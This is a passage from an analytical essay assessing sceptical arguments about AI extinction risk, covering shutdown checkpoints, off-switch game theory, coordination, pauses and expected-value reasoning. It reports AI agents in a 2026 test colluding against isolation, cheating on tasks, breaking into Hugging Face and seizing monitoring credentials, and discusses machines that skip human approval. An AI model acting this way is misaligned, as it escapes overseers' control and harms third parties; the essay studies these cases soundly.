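| 3 | 68% | 51% |
| 5 | 85% | 55% |
| 10 | 98% | 56% |

If all the checkpoints share the same recognition and agreement steps, no number of them can raise the chance of a shutdown above 56%. If the risk would otherwise be 10%, five independent checkpoints would cut it to about 1.5%, while five that share those steps would cut it only to about 4.5%. That is still a large reduction, so the argument deserves some credit even if its checkpoints are far from independent.

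### Intervening after a superintelligence exists

Richards and his co-authors point out that a superintelligence would depend on people for its electricity, chips and data centres. They expect it to realize this and want to preserve us, since we would be as essential to it as oxygen-producing plants are to us. It could do without us only in a fully automated economy, which is a long way off.

The need for human workers is a good reason to doubt that a machine running on today's infrastructure would exterminate everyone. It is a weaker reason to expect people to stay in charge, because a machine can need workers without taking orders from them. The need also ends once robots can do the work. Bengio thinks a self-preserving AI that no longer needed people would have a clear incentive to get rid of them, since they might turn it off.

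Swoboda and colleagues think that people who rely on late checkpoints underestimate what a superintelligence could do. It could make money in financial markets, manipulate public opinion and keep copies of itself in many places. Power grids and banks might also come to depend on it so heavily that shutting it down would cause widespread disruption.

Part of this reply is true by definition, because a superintelligence that is far better than people at practically everything is also better at avoiding shutdown. That part is much weaker for a system only slightly more capable than people, which they would face first if progress is gradual. But the point about disruption applies even to fairly ordinary software, since a bank that finds something odd in its payment system can't simply turn it off for a month.

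### The off-switch game

Whether a machine would let people switch it off also depends on its goals. As the last section described, staying in operation would help with many different goals. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) looked for a kind of machine that would have a reason to leave its off switch alone.

Their machine is designed to do whatever is best for the person it works for, but it is uncertain what that is. It is considering an action worth U to her. It can act without asking, switch itself off (worth 0), or propose the action and wait for her to either allow it or switch the machine off.

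Suppose a machine estimates that an action has a 0.6 chance of being worth +10 and a 0.4 chance of being worth −20. Acting without asking has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20, or −2. If the machine waits, a person who never makes mistakes will approve the action when it is good and switch the machine off when it is bad, so waiting has an expected value of 0.6 × 10, or 6. The machine does best by deferring to her, because her decision reveals whether the action is good.

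In general, let π(U) be the chance that she lets the machine go ahead when the action is worth U. The machine's gain from waiting, compared with its next best option, is

Δ = E[π(U) × U] − max(E[U], 0)

where E means the average over the machine's beliefs. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that Δ is never negative if the person is perfectly rational, and that it is positive as long as the machine thinks the action could be either good or bad for her.

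Now suppose the machine is 95% sure that the action is good and the person makes the wrong choice 20% of the time. Acting is worth 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 20, or 8.5. Waiting is worth 0.95 × 0.8 × 10 − 0.05 × 0.2 × 20, or 7.4. Waiting is worth less because she will sometimes stop a good action, so the machine now prefers to act without asking her.

| Machine's belief that the action is good | Acting | Waiting for a perfect human | Waiting for one who errs 20% of the time | Human error rate at which waiting stops being best |
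|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | −2 | 6 | 3.2 | 43% |
| 95% | 8.5 | 9.5 | 7.4 | 9.5% |

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues find the same trade-off with a more realistic model of error, in which people make most of their mistakes when little is at stake. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the result to any pattern of beliefs and human errors.

Ignoring the switch isn't always bad. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which shouldn't let the toddler switch it off. Designers also can't solve the problem by making the machine as uncertain as possible about what people want, since it would then be of little use. Extra uncertainty reduces a machine's usefulness more when it has more options to choose from, so companies may be tempted to build machines that are too certain.

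A much bigger limitation is that the machine's goal in the game is already to do what is best for the person. A machine whose only goal was to fetch coffee would learn nothing useful from her decision whether to switch it off, because that decision isn't evidence about how much coffee it could fetch. The game shows how a machine with roughly the right goal could stay correctable while it learned the details, but it gives no reason to think that a machine with the wrong goal would let people switch it off.

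Even a machine with the right goal may not always defer. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, study what happens when it knows things the person doesn't. In their example, a person wants help deleting files. Only she knows whether her computer runs the old or the new version of an operating system, and only the machine knows which version its code was written for. The four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these values:

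| | Old code | New code |
|---|---|---|
| Old system | +3 | −5 |
| New system | −1 | +5 |

She can't see which code the machine has, so if it always asks, her best policy is to approve only when she has the new system. The average result is then (−1 + 5) / 4, or 1. If the machine runs old code without asking and asks only about new code, the average rises to (3 − 1 + 5) / 4, or 1.75. So a perfectly helpful machine would sometimes act without a perfectly rational person's approval, because she would be better off on average.

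A helpful machine and a dangerous one might both act without asking the person overseeing them, so refusal to defer is harder to use as a warning sign. Giving her more information may not fix this, because Garber and colleagues show that it can make the machine defer less. She can safely make all the decisions if the machine can tell her everything it has observed, but that seems hard to arrange with a system that knows far more than she could read.

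### Whether people would decline to build it

Swoboda and colleagues think the checkpoint before a superintelligence exists is more promising, and Bengio agrees in a way. He says that if people could coordinate perfectly, they wouldn't strictly need to solve alignment, because they could avoid every experiment with a real risk of creating an AI nobody can control. This is Pinker's advice, with perfect coordination stated as its main condition. But Bengio objects that "humanity is not a single mind but billions of them", with many countries and companies pursuing their own interests.

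Some people think coordination is unnecessary because no company would want to build a dangerous AI. Bengio replies that companies can profit from unsafe products, as fossil fuel companies did and as did the makers of thalidomide, a sedative that caused severe birth defects. When the risk is very uncertain, developers can also easily convince themselves that they will find a solution in time.

These examples fit AI only partly. Much of the damage from fossil fuels falls on people other than the companies that sell them, while an AI catastrophe would also hit the company that caused it. That gives a company a strong reason to avoid a disaster it can see coming, but much less reason to give up a large profit over a small risk that its own engineers doubt. Thalidomide is also an example of a checkpoint that worked. Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the US drug regulator, refused to approve the drug,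 which kept it off the American market while it injured thousands of babies elsewhere. She could block it because the law already required the company to get approval before selling it.

Laws and instructions can also have loopholes. Bengio imagines an AI with a main goal and a set of safety rules written in ordinary language. If the goal is hard to reach without breaking the rules, the AI has to search for a way to satisfy both, and it may find one that obeys the letter of the rules but not their purpose. When corporate lawyers do this, legislators patch the law afterwards. Bengio doubts that we would get many chances to do the same with a superintelligence.

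### Whether gradual progress will give warning

A more careful version of this argument is that people will learn from early failures. If AI improves gradually, weak systems will misbehave in small ways before strong ones can misbehave catastrophically. People will then take the problem more seriously and get better at fixing it, so a failure at one checkpoint will make the next one *more* likely to work. Commercial flying became very safe in roughly this way, as investigators worked out the cause of one crash after another.

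This version at least explains how people would come to recognise the danger, but it holds only if early failures resemble later ones and people learn faster than the systems improve. Swoboda and colleagues point out that AI models have gained new abilities that were hard to predict, and that their developers still understand little about how they work. If the length of the tasks that models can finish also keeps doubling every 3.6 months, then by the time a rule that takes a year to write is ready, models will be able to handle tasks ten times as long as those that prompted it.

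### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a cybersecurity test. OpenAI had turned off some safeguards to measure what the models could do. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI meant to keep apart had found a way to communicate, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Many had mistakenly been given impossible tasks and were looking for ways to cheat. METR thinks they attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the test was scored. Some recognised that the attack was outside their task and went ahead anyway.

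OpenAI published its own technical report on the same day, 26 August. Most of these dates come from it:

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team notices unauthorised communication and internet access |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert, and on-call staff advise that the test needn't stop |
| 5 July | OpenAI discovers that agents have compromised an internal service and takes it offline |
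| 7 July | Cybersecurity tests resume after repairs |
| 8 July | Agents get onto the internet again |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into parts of Hugging Face's systems |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack without knowing who is responsible |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects the attack to its agents, tells Hugging Face and starts containment |
| 21 July | OpenAI publicly says that its models did it |

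Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes how OpenAI missed or didn't act on several opportunities to intervene before the attack. A team saw part of the problem in May, but in early July the leaders in charge of incident response still didn't understand what the agents' messages meant. In June, the responders traced the suspicious activity to the test and let it continue. OpenAI did act in July, but the agents found another way out within days.

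When OpenAI contained the agents, the attack had been over for about a week. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that Hugging Face had caught and contained the attack on its own. METR also found that the attack wound down after many of the agents' runs ended on 12 July, but couldn't tell why so many had ended then.

Switching the models off took more than a week. According to OpenAI, it stopped the tests on 20 July and all training and use of the main model on 25 July, then found another version from the same family on 29 July and shut that down too. By then, agents had also gained administrator access to part of OpenAI's cloud systems. Axios reports that they could read credentials for the company's monitoring tool. An off switch is reliable only if the AI can't take control of the systems people use to monitor and stop it.

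A defender of gradual progress can reasonably count this as an early warning. The agents were trying to pass a test, nobody reported lasting damage on a near-catastrophic scale, and an outside company detected them. OpenAI later found that the set-up it uses for ChatGPT could reduce the models' tendency to compromise computer systems in this test more than a hundredfold. Ordinary customers therefore use models with protections that these agents lacked.

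But an earlier warning had gone unheeded. OpenAI's review found that cheating had increased during the training runs behind the incident, and that training had sometimes rewarded it. Most of what we know about OpenAI's response also comes from OpenAI. METR's three investigators had six days on site, relied heavily on AI agents to read the records, and didn't check the company's account of the warnings.

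### The pauses and the employees' letter

Also in July, employees of leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement with 1,171 signatories in one version, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. The statement asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for slowing automated AI research, in case people need to, but it doesn't call for an immediate pause. The signatories think these tools don't exist yet and that competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone.

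Some companies have slowed down anyway. In August OpenAI paused frontier training and moved resources to safety (Heath, 2026, *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*). On 12 September the four biggest AI companies endorsed a slower pace of development within nine hours of each other (Berkowitz, 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*). Later that month a configuration error gave one of OpenAI's research models limited access to the internet, and the company again paused training of its most capable models.

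This second pause lasted 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. During the pause, OpenAI had teams of agents try to escape from its own systems. It fixed the weaknesses they found and resumed training on 1 October. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) adds that a separate review by METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, had found further weaknesses. OpenAI told the two organisations it had patched those affecting its production safeguards, but they hadn't verified this. By late October, OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents.

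On 30 November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company would delay the main training of its next flagship model by at least six weeks. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that no safety incident caused the delay and Anthropic was moving more than 100 employees to safety and related work. Smaller research projects continue. Hours after Amodei's announcement, OpenAI's leaders proposed flexible limits on how much smarter than humans AI could become.

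These events make the pessimism of Swoboda and colleagues partly out of date. They noted that no leading company joined the pause that the 2023 open letter called for, but in 2026 companies did pause, even though it set them back somewhat. Anthropic's delay is the best evidence for the checkpoints argument, because the company acted before anything had gone wrong.

Worried people can point out that both of OpenAI's pauses followed an incident, and that the first didn't prevent the September escape. Each company also decided for itself when to stop and when it was safe to continue. Amodei thinks only a law can ensure that everyone complies. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts, with little argument, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job. If alignment is harder than he assumes, a six-week delay might be far too short.

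Fear of China is a common reason to doubt that American companies would agree to a longer slowdown. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese companies are six or seven months behind, and would be 13 or 14 months behind if they couldn't follow American work so closely. If American companies held back each new model for another six months, Chinese companies would lose about six months of models to learn from. If these rough estimates are right, the United States could slow down somewhat on its own without losing its lead, and agreement would be easier than many people think.

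Early intervention has already happened, which should lower our estimate of the risk somewhat, particularly for anyone who thought competition would make every pause impossible. But a few weeks' pause by one company is much easier than getting every company and government to give up a profitable system that some experts consider safe. The checkpoints argument assumes that people would recognise the danger and coordinate in that harder case, which is what its defenders need to show. It also depends on some people not being reassured by it, because somebody has to be worried enough to look for the danger and to stop when they find it.

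## "Other problems matter more"

Investigating AI risk takes money, expertise and political attention, which some critics would rather devote to other problems. Not all of them think the danger is imaginary. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, harshly criticized the 2023 open letter calling for a pause, but Techdirt quotes him as calling the fears behind it "valid long-term concerns". He objected that people kept using those concerns to divert attention from present harms.

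### Talk of catastrophe and present harms

*Nature*'s June 2023 editorial "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today" concluded, as Price quotes it, that "fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive". The same month, the AI researcher Timnit Gebru said such warnings were a diversion by people who had invested heavily in AI companies. David Thorstad argued in a 2024 blog post that companies use talk of extinction to look safety-minded and escape pressure over the harm they already do. According to BMJ's *Beyond the robot apocalypse* (2024), catastrophe "sells too well" and makes biased algorithms look trivial by comparison.

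Swoboda and colleagues turn these complaints into an argument:

1. Talk of existential risk increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate policy debates while they argue for self-regulation, helps AI companies steer discussion towards the future, and leads politicians to legislate for future AI.
2. If it has these effects, it distracts from dealing with the harms AI does today.
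3. Therefore it distracts from dealing with the harms AI does today.

The argument that talk of AI risk distracts from other problems is valid, but its conclusion is only about the effects of that talk. Concluding that other problems matter more requires the further premise that the distraction does more harm than the warnings prevent, which nobody can judge without some estimate of the risk.

Swoboda and colleagues find little support for the first premise. Investment in generative AI grew almost eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion in 2023, but the success of ChatGPT explains this more simply than fear of extinction does. Technology executives have a lot of influence, but tobacco and energy executives had it too, and they usually played risks down. As for politicians, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several bills on deepfakes in September 2024 and vetoed one on catastrophic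 risks from the largest models.

The veto is weaker evidence than it looks, because legislators had already spent months on the bill. The following year is a better example, because California passed one law on catastrophic risks from the most advanced models and another on companion chatbots. So a legislature can deal with both in one session, but we can't tell whether California's would have done more about present harms if nobody had mentioned catastrophe.

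The second premise assumes that attention is fixed, so more concern for one problem means less for another. Bengio, in *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks*, replies that the droughts climate change is already causing don't lead anyone to ignore future sea level rise. He adds that audits, safety tests and government oversight would help with both present harms and catastrophic risks, and that in 2023 publicity about extinction did more for the regulation of present harms than any earlier attempt. But some measures help with only one of the two. Swoboda and colleagues concede that removing biased material from training data might do a lot for fairness without helping to prevent a takeover.

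### What the survey experiments found

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether warnings of catastrophe make people care less about present harms. They ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people: 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. Some participants read five news headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Others read about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, or about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in writing style wouldn't affect the results.

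The existential headlines made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in February and 0.25 in June. If the distraction argument is right, the same headlines should have lowered people's ratings of immediate harms. The table shows how those ratings changed compared with the control group.

| Rating of immediate harms | First measured | June 2024 |
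|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them (scale of 1–5) | +0.18 (February) | +0.12 |
| How likely they are (1–10) | +0.36 (May) | +0.07 |
| How much they would matter (1–10) | −0.42 (May) | +0.11 |

Only one of these figures, the fall of 0.42 in May, suggests distraction. It narrowly missed statistical significance after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for testing multiple hypotheses. It didn't recur in June, when the reported p-value implies a 95% confidence interval of roughly −0.2 to +0.4. The June experiment wasn't an exact repeat, since it included no Britons and asked people to rate every harm, not just one from each category. But if existential headlines do make immediate harms seem less important, the effect is probably small.

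Some people have drawn stronger conclusions from these experiments than the results support. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a LessWrong forum post, cites them as showing that the claim of distraction "simply is not true". Hoes was more careful in the University of Zurich's press release, where she said that discussing long-term risks doesn't *automatically* come at the expense of present problems. Survey participants can rate two harms as serious without choosing between them, but a newspaper has only one front page, a committee can hold only so many hearings, and a foundation can't spend the same money on two projects. Reading five headlines once is also very different from being exposed to years of coverage.

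In December 2023 the researcher Erich Grunewald looked for real-world evidence that concern about future AI risks distracts from present harms. Swoboda and colleagues report that he found Google searches for AI ethics had held steady or grown, organisations working on it were still raising money, and President Biden's executive order on AI covered bias, fraud and job losses. These findings suggest that present harms were still getting attention. But interest in AI generally rose after ChatGPT appeared, so the ethics organisations might have grown even faster without competition from concern about future risks. The evidence is also almost three years old.

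More recent evidence about institutions is mixed. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real and what should we do about them* describes how governments moved away from existential risk at their 2025 summit in Paris, after focusing on safety in 2023 and 2024. If extinction did dominate the political agenda, it did so only briefly. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and argue that warnings of extinction haven't mobilised the public, while nearer harms such as job losses and damage to mental health do raise concern. This makes it harder to believe that talk of extinction keeps people from caring about other harms, though it also suggests that people who want to prevent extinction should spend less time talking about it.

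*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models (2026)*, a review of research on treating AI as if it were human, cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential plans for governing AI can obscure well-documented harms. The review treats the effects on funding, expertise and regulators' attention as open questions. Funding may be the least likely of these to be diverted, at least in philanthropy, because some donors give specifically to prevent extinction and wouldn't otherwise have funded work on bias. Government research funding may be easier to divert, since agencies often choose between projects from the same budget.

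Many critics now make a more moderate claim. AlgorithmWatch's *Engaging with Long term AI Risk Narratives* (2025) takes long-term risks seriously but objects to AGI getting "outsized attention" when existing models already need urgent regulation. Brookings similarly recommends that policymakers spend most of their time on more urgent risks while making sure they understand the existential one. These are reasonable positions on how to divide limited resources, and they don't require believing that the existential risk is negligible.

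### Whether fixing human error is enough

Another way to give AI risk a lower priority is to say that ordinary good practice already covers it. AI does harm because people design it carelessly, believe the hype, or use it maliciously, so we should work on those failings and leave superintelligence to the novelists. Swoboda and colleagues call this the Argument from Human Frailty. In a slightly shortened form, it goes:

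1. AI can't threaten humanity's existence without some human failing.
2. So people can reduce the risk by reducing the relevant failings.
3. There are good reasons to reduce those failings anyway.
4. Therefore there is little need to spend much on scenarios involving AGI, superintelligence or an AI takeover.

The human frailty argument has a problem whichever way "failing" is defined. If the word has its usual meaning, the first premise is probably false. Swoboda and colleagues imagine researchers who work independently and each behave sensibly, but whose results turn out to be dangerous in combination. A defender can answer that combining the results without enough care was itself a failing. But if people count as failing whenever technology does harm, the first premise is true by definition and gives no guidance on how to prevent that harm.

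Even if every AI catastrophe requires a human failing, it doesn't follow that we should focus on fixing human failings. Every house fire needs oxygen, but fire services don't try to prevent fires by removing it. A necessary cause may not be the easiest one to change, and some human failings have persisted despite thousands of years of attempts to correct them.

People also need to study the disaster to know which mistakes to avoid. Before the first atomic bomb test, in 1945, physicists had considered whether the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Bengio cites the decision to go ahead, despite some remaining uncertainty, as an example of humans taking excessive risks. The episode also shows why the fourth line of the argument is wrong. General carefulness wouldn't have led anyone at Los Alamos to calculate how nitrogen nuclei behave at extreme temperatures. The physicists did the calculation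 because Edward Teller had raised the possibility of ignition and his colleagues had taken it seriously.

The argument supports making developers, users and regulators more careful, which would reduce many AI risks, including misuse, but it doesn't show that more care would be enough.

### Pascal's wager

Blaise Pascal argued that we should bet on God's existence because the possible reward is infinite. Critics say that people who worry about AI use the same trick by multiplying a tiny probability by an enormous loss and presenting the result as a reason to drop everything else.

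The expected loss from a catastrophe is p × L, where p is its probability and L is the number of lives that would be lost. If L is infinite, the expected loss is infinite for any p above zero. A very large finite L causes a similar problem, because even a tiny p can give a huge expected loss. In 2013 Nick Bostrom took 10¹⁶ as a modest estimate of how many people could live on Earth in the future. Cutting the risk of extinction by one millionth of one percentage point, or 10⁻⁸, would then save 10¹⁶ × 10⁻⁸, or 100 million, lives in expectation.

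The objection is a good one when probabilities are that small. Nobody can tell whether a research grant lowers the risk by one part in a hundred million, has no effect, or raises it by the same amount. There is no agreed probability at which the objection stops applying, but governments act on some quite small ones. In *The Precipice* (2020), Toby Ord puts the chance of an asteroid between one and ten kilometres across hitting the Earth at about one in 6,000 in an average century. Astronomers have found nearly all the near-Earth asteroids of this size, mostly with public money, and hardly anyone compares that work to Pascal's wager.

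Bengio replies that the median AI researcher's estimate of 5% isn't a tiny probability. He adds that AI could do very serious harm short of extinction, so the case for caution needn't involve infinite losses.

A sceptic can answer that the 5% is unreliable. *Red teaming existential risk from AI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, cites the psychologist Philip Tetlock's work on forecasting as evidence that experts overestimate dangers from their own field and that forecasts rapidly become less accurate over longer periods. According to Noema's *The Illusion Of AI’s Existential Risk*, the unknowns grow so quickly further into the future that planning around such forecasts is impractical.

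These are good reasons to doubt the 5%, but they don't show that the true figure is low. A figure 50 times smaller would be 0.1%, which is still higher than the chance of the asteroid. For the true figure to be one in a million, the researchers would have to be wrong by a factor of 50,000. Someone may have a good argument that they are, but it would have to be about AI and not just the weaknesses of surveys. Bengio also distinguishes "unlikely" from "uncertain". He thinks that when a scenario is plausible but its details are unclear, we should work on the details before dismissing it.

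### Counting only people alive today

The size of L is also open to dispute. In *Blog update*, Thorstad (2024) summarises his argument that reducing existential risk is *less* valuable when that risk is high, because a species in constant danger probably doesn't have a long future to protect.

His simplest model shows how this works. Suppose each century that humanity survives is worth v, and the chance of extinction is r in every century. If we get through the present century, the total expected value of this century and all later ones is v/r. Removing the present century's risk completely raises our chance of getting through it from 1 − r to 1, so the gain is

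r × (v/r) = v

If existential risk is the same every century, eliminating it for this century gains only one century's worth of value, however high the risk is. A higher risk means there is more to eliminate, but it also shortens the future we can expect afterwards, and the two effects cancel. The stakes are astronomical only if the risk falls sharply later on and stays low, which Thorstad thinks is questionable.

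The case for prioritizing AI risk can still hold if we count only the next century, because that includes everyone now alive. Suppose there is a 0.1% chance that AI kills all eight billion of us in the next hundred years. That is 8 million expected deaths, or 80,000 a year if the risk is spread evenly. Malaria kills about 600,000 people a year. On these numbers, AI risk would be a serious global problem, with about an eighth as many expected deaths as malaria, even without counting future generations.

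Expected deaths differ somewhat from actual deaths, since AI would most likely kill nobody in a given year. A problem's priority also depends on how much good extra money would do, not just on how many deaths the problem causes. The last column of the table is based on the assumption that spending $100 million a year would cut the risk by a tenth, but nobody knows whether it would.

| Risk of extinction over a century | Expected deaths per year | Cost per expected life saved |
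|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4 million | $250 |
| 1% | 800,000 | $1,250 |
| 0.1% | 80,000 | $12,500 |
| 0.01% | 8,000 | $125,000 |
| One in a million | 80 | $12.5 million |

The charity evaluator GiveWell estimates that the best malaria programmes save a life for roughly $5,000. A donor who cares only about people alive today would therefore do better to buy bed nets if the risk is 0.1%, as the sceptic claims, but to fund work on AI if it is 1%. Governments of rich countries are willing to spend far more to save a life. The US Department of Transportation values preventing one death at more than $13 million, and by that standard the spending would be justified in every row of the table.

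If $100 million cut the risk by only a thousandth, each life saved would cost a hundred times as much. A critic who doubts that anyone knows how to reduce the risk can therefore make a strong case for other priorities, even if the risk is 1%. This argument is better than the comparison with Pascal, and research could help to settle it.

### The benefits of going faster

Some people think that slowing AI down would itself be catastrophic. Marc Andreessen wrote in 2023 that any slowdown would lead to deaths that AI could have prevented. Thorstad counts delayed technology among the harms of efforts against existential risk. This concern is serious because about 60 million people die every year, many from diseases that better science might cure.

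One argument for discounting the risk is that the benefits of advanced AI would be enormous, so we should build it as fast as we can. This is invalid without the premise that getting the benefits sooner outweighs the extra risk. Bengio argues that even if AI would double our life expectancy, it would be better to go slower and cure cancer a little later than to take a serious chance of everyone dying to get there quickly.

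A rough calculation shows how much a delay would have to reduce the risk to be worth it. Suppose advanced AI would prevent a share s of all deaths, and people delay it by d years. The delay costs 60 million × s × d lives. If it also lowers the chance of extinction by Δp, it saves 8 billion × Δp lives on average. The delay therefore saves more lives than it costs when

Δp > 0.0075 × s × d

If AI would prevent every death, a one-year delay has to lower the risk of extinction by more than 0.75 percentage points to save more lives than it loses. If AI would prevent a tenth of deaths, which would still be a major medical achievement, the threshold falls to 0.075 points. Anthropic announced a six-week delay for its next model. For a delay of that length, the threshold in the second case is less than 0.01 points, even if every other company waited too.

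This leaves out a lot. AI might also end poverty or help prevent pandemics, which would make waiting more harmful. If it made people live much longer, we would lose more by waiting, but also more by going extinct. A slowdown needn't delay every benefit, because work on specialised systems for medicine or science could continue. Bengio considers such systems much safer than general ones and wants people to develop them faster.

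But a list of AI's benefits can't replace an estimate of Δp, the amount by which a delay would reduce the risk. Someone who thinks the total risk is 10%, and that a careful extra year would remove a tenth of it, should accept the delay even if AI would otherwise end all death, because the reduction of one percentage point is more than the 0.75 needed to justify waiting. If they thought the total risk was only 0.05%, they should reject a one-year delay even if AI would prevent only a tenth of deaths, since removing the risk completely wouldn't make up for the lives lost by waiting. Two people could therefore agree about AI's medical benefits and still disagree about the delay because they estimate the risk differently.

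## "The people giving the warnings are biased or have been wrong before"

Most people's estimates of the risk depend partly on what others have told them, so a sceptic can give reasons to distrust the warnings without disputing the case itself. He can say that AI companies issue warnings as marketing, that the idea resembles a religion or a film plot, that predictions of doom always fail, or that most experts aren't worried.

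The marketing complaint is popular because companies do seem to gain from the warnings. A product that might end the world sounds powerful enough to be worth investing in. As a reason for thinking there is no danger, the argument is:

1. AI companies profit when people believe AI is dangerously powerful.
2. Therefore AI isn't dangerous.

This argument is invalid because a person's motive for making a claim can't make the claim false. Companies that sell burglar alarms profit from the fear of burglars, for example, but burglars still exist. A motive can, however, make the person's word worthless as evidence.

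### How much a warning should change your mind

Let D be the claim that AI will cause a catastrophe, and let W be the fact that a particular person warns of one. Bayes' theorem gives the probability of D once you have heard the warning:

P(D|W) = P(W|D) × P(D) / [P(W|D) × P(D) + P(W|not D) × P(not D)]

Suppose you think there is a 5% chance that the danger is real, and someone has a 60% chance of warning you if it is and a 20% chance if it isn't. Their warning should raise your estimate to 0.03 / 0.22, or about 14%. If they were equally likely to warn you either way, your estimate should stay at 5%. Likewise, their reassurance should lower your estimate only if they are more likely to give it when the danger isn't real.

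| What you hear | Chance of hearing it if the danger is real | Chance if it isn't | Your estimate, starting from 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| A warning that depends on the facts | 60% | 20% | 14% |
| A warning the speaker would give anyway | 90% | 90% | 5% |
| Reassurance that depends on the facts | 20% | 60% | 1.7% |
| Reassurance the speaker would give anyway | 90% | 90% | 5% |

Suppose an executive's warning raised your estimate of AI risk from 5% to 14%, and you later learn that he says the same thing to every investor. Your estimate should return to 5%, and it should fall further only if some of the original 5% also came from warnings like his. Exposing a speaker's motive cancels his testimony but doesn't affect an estimate that rests on other grounds, such as experiments or the difficulty of alignment.

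Additional warnings add evidence only if they are independent. Two independent warnings, each three times as likely if the danger is real as if it is not, would raise a 5% estimate of the risk to about 32%. If the second speaker is repeating the first, the estimate should stay at 14%, its level after the first warning. Kauk (2026) gives an extreme example in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*. He asked 241 language models for the probability of extinction or something similarly bad, and 90% of them answered between 3.5% and 15.8%. Almost a fifth of their explanations mentioned experts, surveys or forecasts. The models had probably learned the number from people, so their 241 answers provide hardly more evidence than one answer would.

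The people who give warnings can also be a selected group. In autumn 2026 the non-profit Palisade Research published interviews with twelve current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, several of whom spoke openly about extinction. Palisade found them through its own contacts and admits that safety staff are overrepresented, according to SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*. These companies employ thousands of people, so Palisade could probably have found twelve worried ones whether or not the danger was real. One interviewee, Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind, invited viewers to be suspicious of her because an AI company pays her.

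### Who gains by speaking

Marketing doesn't explain all of the warnings. Turing and Good wrote about machines surpassing people decades before anyone sold chatbots. The heads of several AI companies signed the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Extinction Risk* in 2023, but so did many professors, including Bengio, who had no chatbot to promote.

Marc Andreessen made a subtler version of the complaint in 2023. He borrowed the economist Bruce Yandle's distinction between Baptists, who supported Prohibition because they believed alcohol was harmful, and bootleggers, who expected to profit from the ban. The bootleggers in AI, he argued, are executives who want regulation to keep out competitors. Some executives may want that. But Andreessen's firm invests in AI companies, so he profits from unrestricted development and would probably offer reassurance whether or not it was justified. If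 we discount warnings from people who profit from them, we should also give his assurances little weight and judge his arguments separately. The same applies to safety charities, which raise money by warning people.

A warning is better evidence when the speaker gives something up to make it. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic after three years of training models there and at OpenAI, and accused both companies of gambling with people's lives. International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* quotes him as saying "This is not a marketing stunt" and reports his claim that executives sound sensible in the press but express fear in private. This is one man's account of private conversations, but if he is right, the executives' public warnings understate what they believe, which is the opposite of what one would expect from hype.

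When someone makes a sacrifice to give a warning, that is good evidence that he is sincere but much weaker evidence that he is right. In 1844, some followers of the American preacher William Miller left their crops unharvested because they expected Christ to return that October. Coxon is in a much better position to judge how fast AI is improving than they were to predict Christ's return, but his job gave him less insight into what a superintelligence would want.

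By the same reasoning, reassurance deserves extra attention when it goes against the speaker's interests. If a safety researcher said that her field was unnecessary, that should lower our estimate of the risk more than the same statement from an investor.

### Religion and science fiction

The web developer Maciej Cegłowski gave the best-known version of the comparison with religion in his 2016 talk *Superintelligence: The Idea That Eats Smart People*. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a safety research group that Yudkowsky co-founded, replied in 2017. MIRI's *Response to Cegłowski on superintelligence* divides his criticisms into eleven from the "inside view", which means examining the reasoning, and eleven from the "outside view", which means judging an idea by how similar-looking ideas have turned out.

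One inside-view criticism is that great intelligence may not bring great power, since Stephen Hawking was much smarter than a cat but couldn't easily have controlled one. MIRI answers that an AI with an internet connection could hire someone to put the cat in its carrier. Both arguments are about AI rather than the people warning about it.

The outside-view criticisms are mostly about the people who believe in AI risk. Critics argue that people have often expected the world to change completely in their lifetimes, and most of them were wrong. They also argue that believing in superintelligence makes programmers feel important and leads them to other strange ideas, such as that we live in a simulation. MIRI replies that many people wrongly thought they could fly, but anyone who bet against the Wright brothers for that reason would have lost. It adds that the same objection would have led people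 to dismiss Norman Borlaug, the crop scientist often credited with saving a billion lives, if he had predicted what he would achieve.

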